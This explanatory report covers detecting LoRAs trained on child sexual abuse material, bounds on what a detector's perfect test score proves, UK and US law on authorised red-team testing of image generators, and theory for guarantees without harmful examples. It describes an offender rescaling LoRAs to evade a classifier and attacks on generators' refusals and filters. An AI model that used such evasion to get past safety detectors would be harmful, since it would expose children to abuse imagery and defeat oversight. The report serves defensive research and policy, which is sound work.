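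Both classifiers were almost perfect when training and test LoRAs came from the same image collections. The researchers regard this result as a ceiling, but it may also be a warning, because the settings included LoRAs trained for a single step, some of which can hardly have changed what the model draws. A classifier that gets nearly all of those right may be responding to very faint traces of content, or to something other than content.

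In a harder test, the researchers left one ordinary and one adult collection out of training. Gaussian probing still did well, but raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev. To find out why, the researchers tested whether each method could distinguish LoRAs trained on two collections of the same kind, such as two sets of ordinary photographs. A method that responds only to sexual content should fail this test. On those two generators, Gaussian probing did little better than chance, while raw weights could distinguish the collections. On SDXL, Gaussian probing seems to have used both the content and the identity of the collection.

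Detection also depends on which layers the activations come from. Some LoRAs change only the text encoder, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, detection using only activations from the image network caught none of these. Adding activations from the text encoder raised the detection rate by 28 percentage points.

### The rescaling test

The researchers then collected about a thousand SDXL LoRAs from CivitAI, roughly half of them adult. The two methods did equally well on these. But people who make adult LoRAs tend to train them differently. The median rank, which sets how much a LoRA can change the model, was 64 for adult LoRAs and 32 for ordinary ones, and the median learning rate was twice as high for adult LoRAs. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as the one using raw weights, which suggests that the raw-weight classifier had learned to recognise large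 changes.

An offender could hide such a difference without giving up much. To simulate this, the researchers rescaled the test LoRAs so that size carried no information:

| Classifier | AUROC before rescaling | AUROC after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The false alarm rate of the raw-weight classifier also rose by 20%. The paper describes the rescaling as preserving what each LoRA does, but changing layers by different amounts would normally alter a LoRA's effect somewhat. More importantly, the test covered only one simple manipulation, and the simulated offender was not trying to defeat Gaussian probing. Suriyakumar and colleagues call for tests of other manipulations, and ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it to them privately because organisations may already be deploying the method with Thorn.

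### Results on real CSAM LoRAs

For the main test, the researchers worked through authorised bodies, which kept control of all the LoRAs that offenders had specialised for CSAM. There were 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. About a thousand LoRAs from CivitAI served as ordinary and adult examples.

The classifier identified every CSAM LoRA on all three generators. Using raw weights gave much worse results, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87, probably because raw weights have too many dimensions for a classifier to learn from so few cases. For FLUX.1-dev, the authorised bodies' security and computing limits allowed only four samples of noise per LoRA, compared with 512 for the other two generators.

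The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary LoRAs as trained on CSAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.2% on FLUX.1-dev. For adult LoRAs, the paper's text and one of its captions are hard to reconcile, but they give rates from about 2% to 4%. Some of those flags may be correct, since people may have uploaded LoRAs trained partly on CSAM. A site that received 200,000 harmless LoRAs a month would wrongly flag 2,000 of them at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 8,000 at 4%. Its moderators couldn't check a flagged LoRA by generating images with it, because the images might be CSAM.

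Gaussian probing avoids generating CSAM but still uses examples. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, training a classifier on four-fifths of the LoRAs, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every LoRA had been tested. Each classifier was therefore trained on real CSAM LoRAs, which exist only because offenders made them. A platform without an authorised partner could not have trained one. The paper reports no test of a classifier trained only on lawful LoRAs, which would show how much the CSAM LoRAs contributed.

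The method also tests only whether someone trained a given LoRA directly on CSAM. It doesn't cover merged models, or a harmless-looking LoRA that becomes dangerous when combined with another. Developers can't use it to find out whether a new generator can already combine children with sexual content. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave that problem, where labelled examples would be even scarcer, to future work.

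### What a test with no misses can establish

A detector that misses nothing in a small test may still miss a good deal in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out only those miss rates for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate we cannot rule out is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact one-sided binomial bound. Applied to the CSAM results, it gives:

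| Generator | CSAM LoRAs tested | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

A tester would need 299 cases without a miss to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Hotlines and the police hold very many images, so tests of this size are feasible for images, but perhaps not for LoRAs.

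The bound is valid only if the cases are independent. If one person made several of the LoRAs from similar pictures, the classifier may catch all of them or none. Suppose the 34 SDXL LoRAs came from ten people and the classifier always treated one person's LoRAs alike. The test would then have only ten independent cases, and the bound would rise from 8% to 26%. Cross-validation makes the problem worse, because it can put one of a person's LoRAs in the training set and a near-copy in the test set.

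It also assumes that the cases are representative of what offenders will upload. Authorised bodies can supply only LoRAs that somebody has found, and better-hidden ones may differ. The CSAM LoRAs may also differ from the CivitAI ones in ways unrelated to their content, such as their makers' training habits. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold how the CSAM LoRAs were obtained and verified so that nobody can use the paper to find them. This is a good reason, but readers can't check either assumption without those details. A sample of past LoRAs also can't represent what offenders will upload if they change their methods after learning about the detector.

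### The UK's testing defence

Britain has passed a law that could allow direct tests of generators, although the defence it provides for doesn't seem to be available yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes, including making or possessing indecent images of children and offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that when the government put the proposal to the House of Lords in November 2025, it said developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from testing.

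An earlier version of the bill allowed tests only to investigate generators built for child abuse. The act also allows tests of whether any technology, including mainstream models, can be used to create prohibited material. Ministers may authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. AISI expects ministers to choose only a small number of organisations.

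The regulations may charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation, and make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Home Office argues in its memorandum that ministers need this flexibility because the technology and the list of testers will change. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but Parliament does not vote on each tester.

The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. AISI says it will work with the Home Office, companies, police, academics and child-safety groups on the conditions, which should prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing.

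The wording fits an attack on an image generator, including its refusals and filters. It fits a standalone detector less well, because a detector doesn't create images. It also doesn't mention training a defence on CSAM, so a developer who used an authorised test to find a weakness might still have to repair it with lawful data. The legal defence applies only to British offences, so it would not protect an American company's staff from prosecution in the United States.

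Another part of the act could make research on LoRAs harder. It criminalises making, possessing or supplying a generator built or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the testing defence could allow organisations to hold such models for research, and the offence has its own defence for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Once the offence takes effect, anyone in Britain who repeats the experiment on CSAM LoRAs will probably need one of these defences.

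### AISI's protocol with Thorn

AISI and Thorn have also published a safety protocol for developers and sites that host models. It sets out ways to reduce the risk that users prompt or adapt a model to produce CSAM, and suggests that hosting sites use monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. The protocol is guidance and does not authorise testing. AISI describes it as a guide to acting on the results of authorised tests and managing risks that those tests don't cover.

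The protocol lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem. This also affects testing, because software would have to judge most of the images in a large test of a generator. If it missed 20% of the abusive ones, the measured success rate of an attack would be a fifth too low.

### Proposals in the United States

American testers have no comparable route. Neither Arkansas's exemption for adversarial testing nor the *Anderegg* ruling protects them from federal charges of producing CSAM, and Senator Cornyn's PROACTIV AI Data Act would cover only material that companies collect by accident.

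Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who has called for hearings on a safe harbour, told Mithani that a short, narrow federal statute would do the most good. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute genuine testers. It did something similar in 2022, when it said it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law on computer crime. An executive order is another option. However, a later administration could withdraw either the letter or the order, and testers might hesitate to risk prison for that reason. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for more than a few of them.

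### Arguments for and against exemptions

Supporters of testing argue that the ban restrains the people trying to fix these models, who work "with one hand tied behind their backs", as Pfefferkorn put it, while offenders already attack the models without limits. Tens of millions of people use the leading generators, so finding and fixing a weakness before release could prevent far more abuse images than the test creates.

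The most serious objection is that a test can produce CSAM, which does harm even if nobody shares it. It might resemble a real child, and a person may have to look at it. Testers can limit this harm by stopping each method of attack at its first success, so that the test produces at most one abusive image per method. If 299 attempts with one method all failed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the method succeeds less than 1% of the time. That would be useful to a company that monitors its users, but holding off an offender for twenty years would require a far lower success rate, one in 3.5 million.

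Opponents also fear that offenders would pose as safety workers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would limit the safe harbour to a company's employees and contractors. Britain's approach is to approve each tester in advance, which is safer but probably excludes small developers and independent researchers. Some members of Congress object on political grounds that a safe harbour would help large technology companies when Congress ought to punish them. This seems weak as an argument about child safety, because an untested model puts children at risk whoever owns it.

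A more practical worry is that companies will treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe. AISI warns that pre-release checks on a base model cannot fully prevent misuse, especially when people can run and alter the model on their own computers. A test of an open-weight generator would have to include fine-tuning, and if that fine-tuning succeeded, even an authorised tester would have built the kind of model that Britain's new offence bans.

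Some campaigners think the British law should require companies to carry out tests, rather than only permit them. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory. When a member of Parliament asked about such a requirement in February 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to existing law and to measures already in the bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

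## What can be proved without harmful examples

An authorised partner can bound a detector's miss rate by running it on real cases. A developer without such a partner has to derive a bound from assumptions. In this section, assurance means a bound on missed harm that holds under stated assumptions:

Pr[miss rate ≤ ε for every harmful distribution Q in 𝒬] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the developer's training data, and 𝒬 is the set of harms that the assumptions allow. The bound is useful only alongside a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flags everything misses nothing. If 𝒬 includes harms that look just like benign inputs, no useful bound exists, as the earlier threshold example showed. Each substitute for harmful examples therefore needs an assumption that narrows 𝒬:

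| What the developer has | What a bound must assume | What it takes to check the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Benign examples | Harmful inputs keep a known distance from benign ones, or something similar | Harmful examples |
| Benign examples and unlabelled traffic | The traffic contains the harm, and otherwise matches the benign examples | Labels for some of the traffic |
| The same, with the option to abstain | The correct rule belongs to a known, limited family | Labelled examples of both kinds |
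| Known harms, proxies, or synthetic examples written from a specification | The real harm resembles them, and one rule suits both | Real harmful examples, some of them labelled |
| A narrow permitted set | Nothing in the set is harmful, and the system can prove that an output belongs to it | A review of the permitted set |

### When benign data are enough

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors trained only on benign data. A detector's risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong, (1 − π)F + πM, where F is its false alarm rate, M is its miss rate and π is the share of inputs that are harmful. Detection is learnable if some training method brings this risk arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable as the benign sample grows, whichever of the allowed distributions the inputs come from.

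The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives an exact condition for the simplest case, with one benign distribution, one harmful distribution and an unknown π. Detection is learnable if and only if, for every π,

min[(1 − π)F + πM] = (1 − π) min F + π min M

The left side uses a single detector, which has to keep both false alarms and misses low, while the right side allows one detector to minimise false alarms and a different one to minimise misses. The two sides are equal only if a single detector can do both as well as two separate detectors.

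Overlap between benign and harmful inputs breaks this condition. Suppose that half of benign requests are about cooking and half about chemistry, while half of harmful requests are about the same chemistry and half are openly about weapons. A detector that passes everything has no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses, so the right side is zero. But a single detector must either pass the chemistry requests, with an error of π/2, or flag them, with an error of (1 − π)/2. The left side is the smaller of these errors, which is above zero when both kinds of request occur.

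More benign data would not help, because the benign sample looks the same whatever share of requests, π, is harmful. Yet the best choice is to pass chemistry requests if π is a quarter and to flag them if it is three quarters. A developer could avoid depending on π by fixing the false alarm rate at 50%, but would then have to choose whether to flag cooking or chemistry, and benign data cannot show which of them the harmful requests resemble.

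Fang and colleagues prove that if the distributions can be anything, detection is not learnable for any family containing at least two different detectors. They prove similar results for AUROC. They also prove that, even if overlap is ruled out, detection is not learnable from benign data alone for families with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions on the family. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. (Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.) A finite VC dimension is what makes ordinary two-class learning possible, and neural networks generally have one.

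Detection without overlap is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors being considered contains almost every possible detector. Digital images meet the first requirement, but even for images made of just 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, the number of possible images has 7,399 digits, so the theorem offers developers little practical help.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the necessary sample size depend on the benign distribution. They proved that ruling out overlap was still not enough to guarantee it, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. For any training method, there are distributions on which the expected risk is at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of inputs that are harmful, so the risk is at least a quarter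 when that share is half.

They also found assumptions that do suffice. One is that every harmful input lies more than a known distance τ from every benign one. The detector then accepts anything within τ of a benign training example and flags the rest. It never misses a harmful input, however small the sample, and its false alarm rate falls as the examples cover more of the benign region.

Covering that region can take an enormous number of examples. If inputs have one feature that ranges from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, five well-placed examples are enough. With ten such features, it takes at least 5¹⁰ examples, or nearly ten million. Real benign data fill much less of the space, which reduces the number, but images and text have far more than ten features.

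Another sufficient assumption is that the benign region is convex and the benign data have a density. Convexity means that any point on a straight line between two benign inputs is also benign, so the detector can accept everything between its training examples. Convexity is a risky assumption for CSAM because, in a network's feature space, a point between a picture of a child and a picture of adult pornography might represent the forbidden combination.

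The assumption of a known gap τ between benign and harmful inputs fails for many requests, because a student and a poisoner can type the same question. Images avoid this problem if the law judges a picture only by what it shows, because the same picture can't be both lawful and unlawful. But pictures of someone at 17 and at 18 may be almost identical, so τ would have to be tiny. The developer must also know τ in advance, and can't learn from benign examples how close the nearest harmful input is.

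### Unlabelled traffic in place of labelled harm

A developer can learn more from a second sample that contains some harm, even if nobody knows which cases are harmful. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, assume that this unlabelled sample comes from a mixture

U = (1 − π)P + πQ

where P is the benign distribution, Q the harmful one and π the unknown share of harm. If u, p and q are the densities, dividing by p gives

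u(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x)

The best possible detector ranks inputs by q(x)/p(x), how much more common an input is among harmful cases than among benign ones. The developer can't calculate this ratio, but can estimate u(x)/p(x) by training an ordinary classifier to tell the unlabelled sample from the benign one. As long as π is above zero, both ratios rank inputs in the same order.

Suppose that 1% of traffic is harmful, and that a pattern appears in 1% of benign examples (p) and 1.5% of all traffic (u). The ratio u/p is 1.5, so q/p is (1.5 − 0.99)/0.01, or 51, where q is the pattern's frequency among harmful inputs. The pattern is therefore 51 times as common among harmful inputs as among benign ones, and calculating this doesn't require labeling any harmful inputs.

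Blanchard and colleagues proved the same result in terms of detectors. Under a mild condition, among all detectors with a given false alarm rate, the one that flags the most traffic also catches the most harm. This holds for any distribution Q of harmful inputs, even when they fall where benign inputs are common and one-class detection would miss them.

The guarantee weakens when harm is rare. For samples of n inputs each, the gap between the trained detector's miss rate and the best possible one is at most about

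(1/π) × √(V/n)

where V is the VC dimension, leaving out constants and logarithms. If 100 of a platform's million daily uploads are harmful, 1/π is 10,000. Even with V at 1, limiting the gap to ten percentage points would take ten billion uploads, or 27 years of traffic. If 1% of uploads were harmful, it would take a million. These are worst-case figures, and a detector may do well with much less data, but then the developer has no proof of it.

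The method also assumes that traffic differs from the benign sample only because of the harm. New harmless topics break this assumption, so someone has to check labelled cases to find out whether the detector has learned to flag the harm or the new topics.

Unlabelled traffic gives only one-sided evidence about what share of it is harmful. If a detector flags 1% of benign inputs and 2% of traffic, then at least 1 − 0.98/0.99, or about 1%, of the traffic is new in some way. But Blanchard and colleagues prove that, except in special cases such as a finite set of inputs, no useful upper limit on the harmful share holds for all distributions, because some of the harm could always be too similar to benign traffic to separate from it. For a crime that nobody has committed yet, the harmful share is zero and the traffic contains no information about the crime. Blanchard and colleagues propose adding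 a few artificial, evenly spread points to the traffic, so that the method falls back on one-class detection in that case.

Whether a company may lawfully use its traffic this way probably depends on what the traffic contains. Written requests fall outside the US definition of CSAM, so the main obstacles to using them may be privacy law and the company's promises to users. Images are harder because the method works only if the stored sample includes CSAM, which is still CSAM when nobody has labelled it. It is unclear whether the narrow exception for embeddings would cover every upload, including undetected CSAM. A hotline or police force could run the method on its own material, but it usually has labels already, so it needs the method less.

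### Guarantees from abstaining

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the system to abstain, for example by passing an input to a human reviewer. They mention detecting illegal images with no illegal training examples as a possible use. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes labelled training examples, which may all be benign, and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may come from anywhere:

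1. Choose a rule h, from a known family, that fits the training labels. If all the examples are benign, h may simply pass everything.
2. Search the family for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no rule in the family disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the test inputs, not counting those already set aside.

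The proof assumes that the family contains the correct rule. The correct rule agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the search would find a rule that disagreed with h that much and continue. So when the search stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the batch, even if an attacker who knew the whole algorithm chose the test inputs.

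For later inputs from the same test distribution U, the formal guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

errors on U ≤ 2ε and abstentions on P ≤ ε, where ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + (8/n) ln(16/δ)

Here d is the family's VC dimension, and there are n training examples and n test inputs. If d is 10, n is a million and δ is 5%, then ε is about 3.4%. A large neural network has a much higher VC dimension. If d is a million, reaching the same ε would take about 180 billion training examples and as many test inputs.

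The bound limits errors as a share of all test inputs, not just the harmful ones. If one upload in 10,000 is harmful, a system can miss every harmful upload and still have an error rate of only 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer can get fewer errors by accepting more abstentions, and that the share of benign inputs the system abstains on grows roughly as d/(nε). An error limit of one input in 100,000 would mean missing at most a tenth of the harmful uploads. Meeting that limit while abstaining on at most 1% of benign inputs would take on the order of 100 million examples when d is 10, before constants and logarithms.

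Abstentions can be much more common on test traffic than on benign data:

abstentions on U ≤ abstentions on P + TV(P, U)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If TV is 0.3 and the system abstains on 1% of benign inputs, it may abstain on up to 31% of the traffic. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, it may abstain on everything. That would be the right response if the traffic were all abuse images, but the system would respond the same way to harmless pictures in a new style.

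The unlabelled test inputs are essential. An attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely, and each copy looks normal by itself, so the problem is visible only in a batch. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also describes such inputs as provably necessary. A platform could check uploads in daily batches, but a chatbot has to answer immediately. It could use a rule fitted to yesterday's traffic, though the guarantee would no longer hold if attackers changed their behaviour today. Holding a batch that may contain CSAM raises the same legal problem as training on unlabelled traffic.

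The assumption about the correct rule is also hard to meet. Whether a chemistry question is harmful may depend on who is asking, and then no rule based only on the question can always be right. If the best rule in the family is wrong 1% of the time, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies the idea of abstaining to generative models. It combines several models into a system that either produces an output or abstains, and proves that the system's risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group. The system needs no harmful examples, but the safe models' outputs must overlap enough for it to find something they would all plausibly produce. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) says that the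 method assumes more safe models than unsafe ones, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes unsafe models. For CSAM, several image generators trained on similar web data may all be able to combine children with sexual content, in which case a guarantee relative to the safest of them would offer little protection.

### From a proxy to the real harm

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a rule that learns from one distribution, the source, and faces another, the target. The source could be a proxy, a set of known harms or synthetic examples written from a specification. For every rule h in a family,

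target error of h ≤ source error of h + D/2 + λ

D measures the distance between the two distributions relative to this family of rules. Two rules may disagree at different rates on source inputs and on target inputs, and D is twice the largest gap between those rates over all pairs of rules in the family. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family can achieve.

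To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong there too or the two rules disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most D/2 higher than their disagreement rate on the source, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate on the source is therefore at most the sum of their source errors. So the target error of h is at most its source error, plus D/2, plus the source and target errors of h*, which sum to λ.

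If a detector is wrong on 5% of proxy images, D/2 is 0.10 and λ is 0.03, then it is wrong on at most 18% of target images. But the developer can measure only the 5%. Suppose that a rule makes no errors on the proxy, and consider three possibilities:

- Target inputs follow the same distribution as the proxy and have the same correct labels. Both D and λ are zero.
- Target inputs all lie where the proxy has none. For a flexible enough family, D/2 is 1, its highest possible value.
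- Target inputs follow the same distribution as the proxy but have the opposite labels. D is zero, but λ is 1, because any rule that is right about an input in one distribution is wrong about it in the other.

The proxy data are identical in all three cases, so any estimate the developer makes from them will be identical too, and it can be right in at most one case. A sample of unlabelled target inputs would be enough to estimate D. Estimating λ also requires target labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this kind of term "nonestimable".

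An authorised partner could estimate D by training a classifier to tell proxy images from real ones, then return only the estimate. But D may be too large for the bound to be useful. Fomin reported 96.6% accuracy in identifying which dataset a prompt came from. If a classifier separated equal-sized samples of proxy and real images that accurately, D/2 would be at least about 0.93, and the bound would allow an error rate above 93%. The detector could still work, because the same rule can work on two collections that differ in style.

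Ben-David and colleagues also show how to combine many source examples with a few labelled target examples. With the best weighting, their bound is at least as tight as with either kind of data alone. So a hotline that can train on even a small set of real images could both test and improve a model that a developer built from proxies.

### The argument for an allowlist

The strongest argument that benign data can provide assurance applies to a system that serves only outputs it can prove belong to a narrow permitted set. If nothing in the set is harmful, the system never serves anything harmful, however clever the attacker is. The developer needs to understand what is permitted but does not need to recognise harm.

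Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure considers every pair of benign and harmful distributions that fits the assumptions and could have produced the benign sample. It accepts an input only if the input lies outside the harmful region in every such pair. The procedure never misses a harmful input if the assumptions are true, but it accepts almost nothing if they allow too many pairs.

An AI museum guide that chooses among 200 prewritten answers fully meets the requirements, because a person can read all 200 and no prompt can produce anything else. The same is true of a furniture shop's picture tool that can only arrange approved models of chairs and tables. Both systems are safe by design, so nobody needs to test them on harmful material.

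Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, extend the idea to a language model that writes its own answers. Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model trained only on text from the permitted subject. The main model L proposes an answer y to a prompt x, and the system serves it only if

log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where G(y) is the probability the guide gives to the answer, N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a threshold. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times, and then the system abstains. For every possible prompt, the probability that the system serves y is at most

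2^(kN) × T × G(y)

This bound follows almost directly from the rule, because the system never serves an answer whose probability under L exceeds 2^(kN) G(y), and T attempts can multiply that limit by at most T. The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so an attacker can't change G(y) by rewording the prompt. For a 20-token answer with k = 5 and T = 1, the chance of serving the answer is at most about 10⁻³⁰ if the guide gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. If the guide gives each token a probability of one in ten, the bound is above 1 and doesn't restrict the answer.

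Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on medical questions, and treated general-knowledge answers as forbidden. ε is the highest bound on any forbidden answer in their test set:

| Limit on each forbidden answer, ε | Questions answered correctly and accepted |
|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

At an ε of 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. According to Emde and colleagues, a service that receives ten requests per second needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one forbidden response a year.

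The guarantee covers only one exact wording at a time, so it is weaker than it looks from these tiny numbers. If the same forbidden instructions have 100,000 possible wordings, each with a bound of 10⁻⁵, the bound on producing any of them is their sum, 1, which guarantees nothing. The developer also needs forbidden answers to calculate ε. General-knowledge answers are easy to find, but for a secret weapon design, an agency with security clearance would have to run the guide on the real details and report the highest bound.

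The premise that nothing permitted is harmful can fail even for a narrow model. A medical assistant has to discuss doses, and some of that information would help a poisoner. Emde and colleagues concede that their guide probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that it ignores context. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, but the system might also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. VALID is therefore much more reliable at keeping a medical assistant from explaining tax fraud than at keeping it from giving dangerous medical advice.

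The argument fails for a general-purpose model because the permitted set would have to include chemistry, medicine, fiction and family photographs, and so would overlap with harmful uses. Similarity to ordinary text would not prove that an answer was harmless. Concept fusion is a further problem for images, because a guide trained on lawful pictures of children and lawful adult pornography might assign a high probability to the combination. The developer could shrink the permitted set until nothing in it was harmful, but the model would no longer be general-purpose.

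A generator restricted to pictures without people falls in between. Excluding all people also excludes CSAM that depicts them, and a developer can lawfully test a person detector on millions of ordinary photographs. But a low miss rate on those photographs doesn't prove a low miss rate on CSAM, because the bound linking the two again contains two terms that the developer can't measure. The furniture tool avoids this problem because it can't draw people.

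An allowlist also works only while the developer controls the system, so it can't protect an open-weight model.
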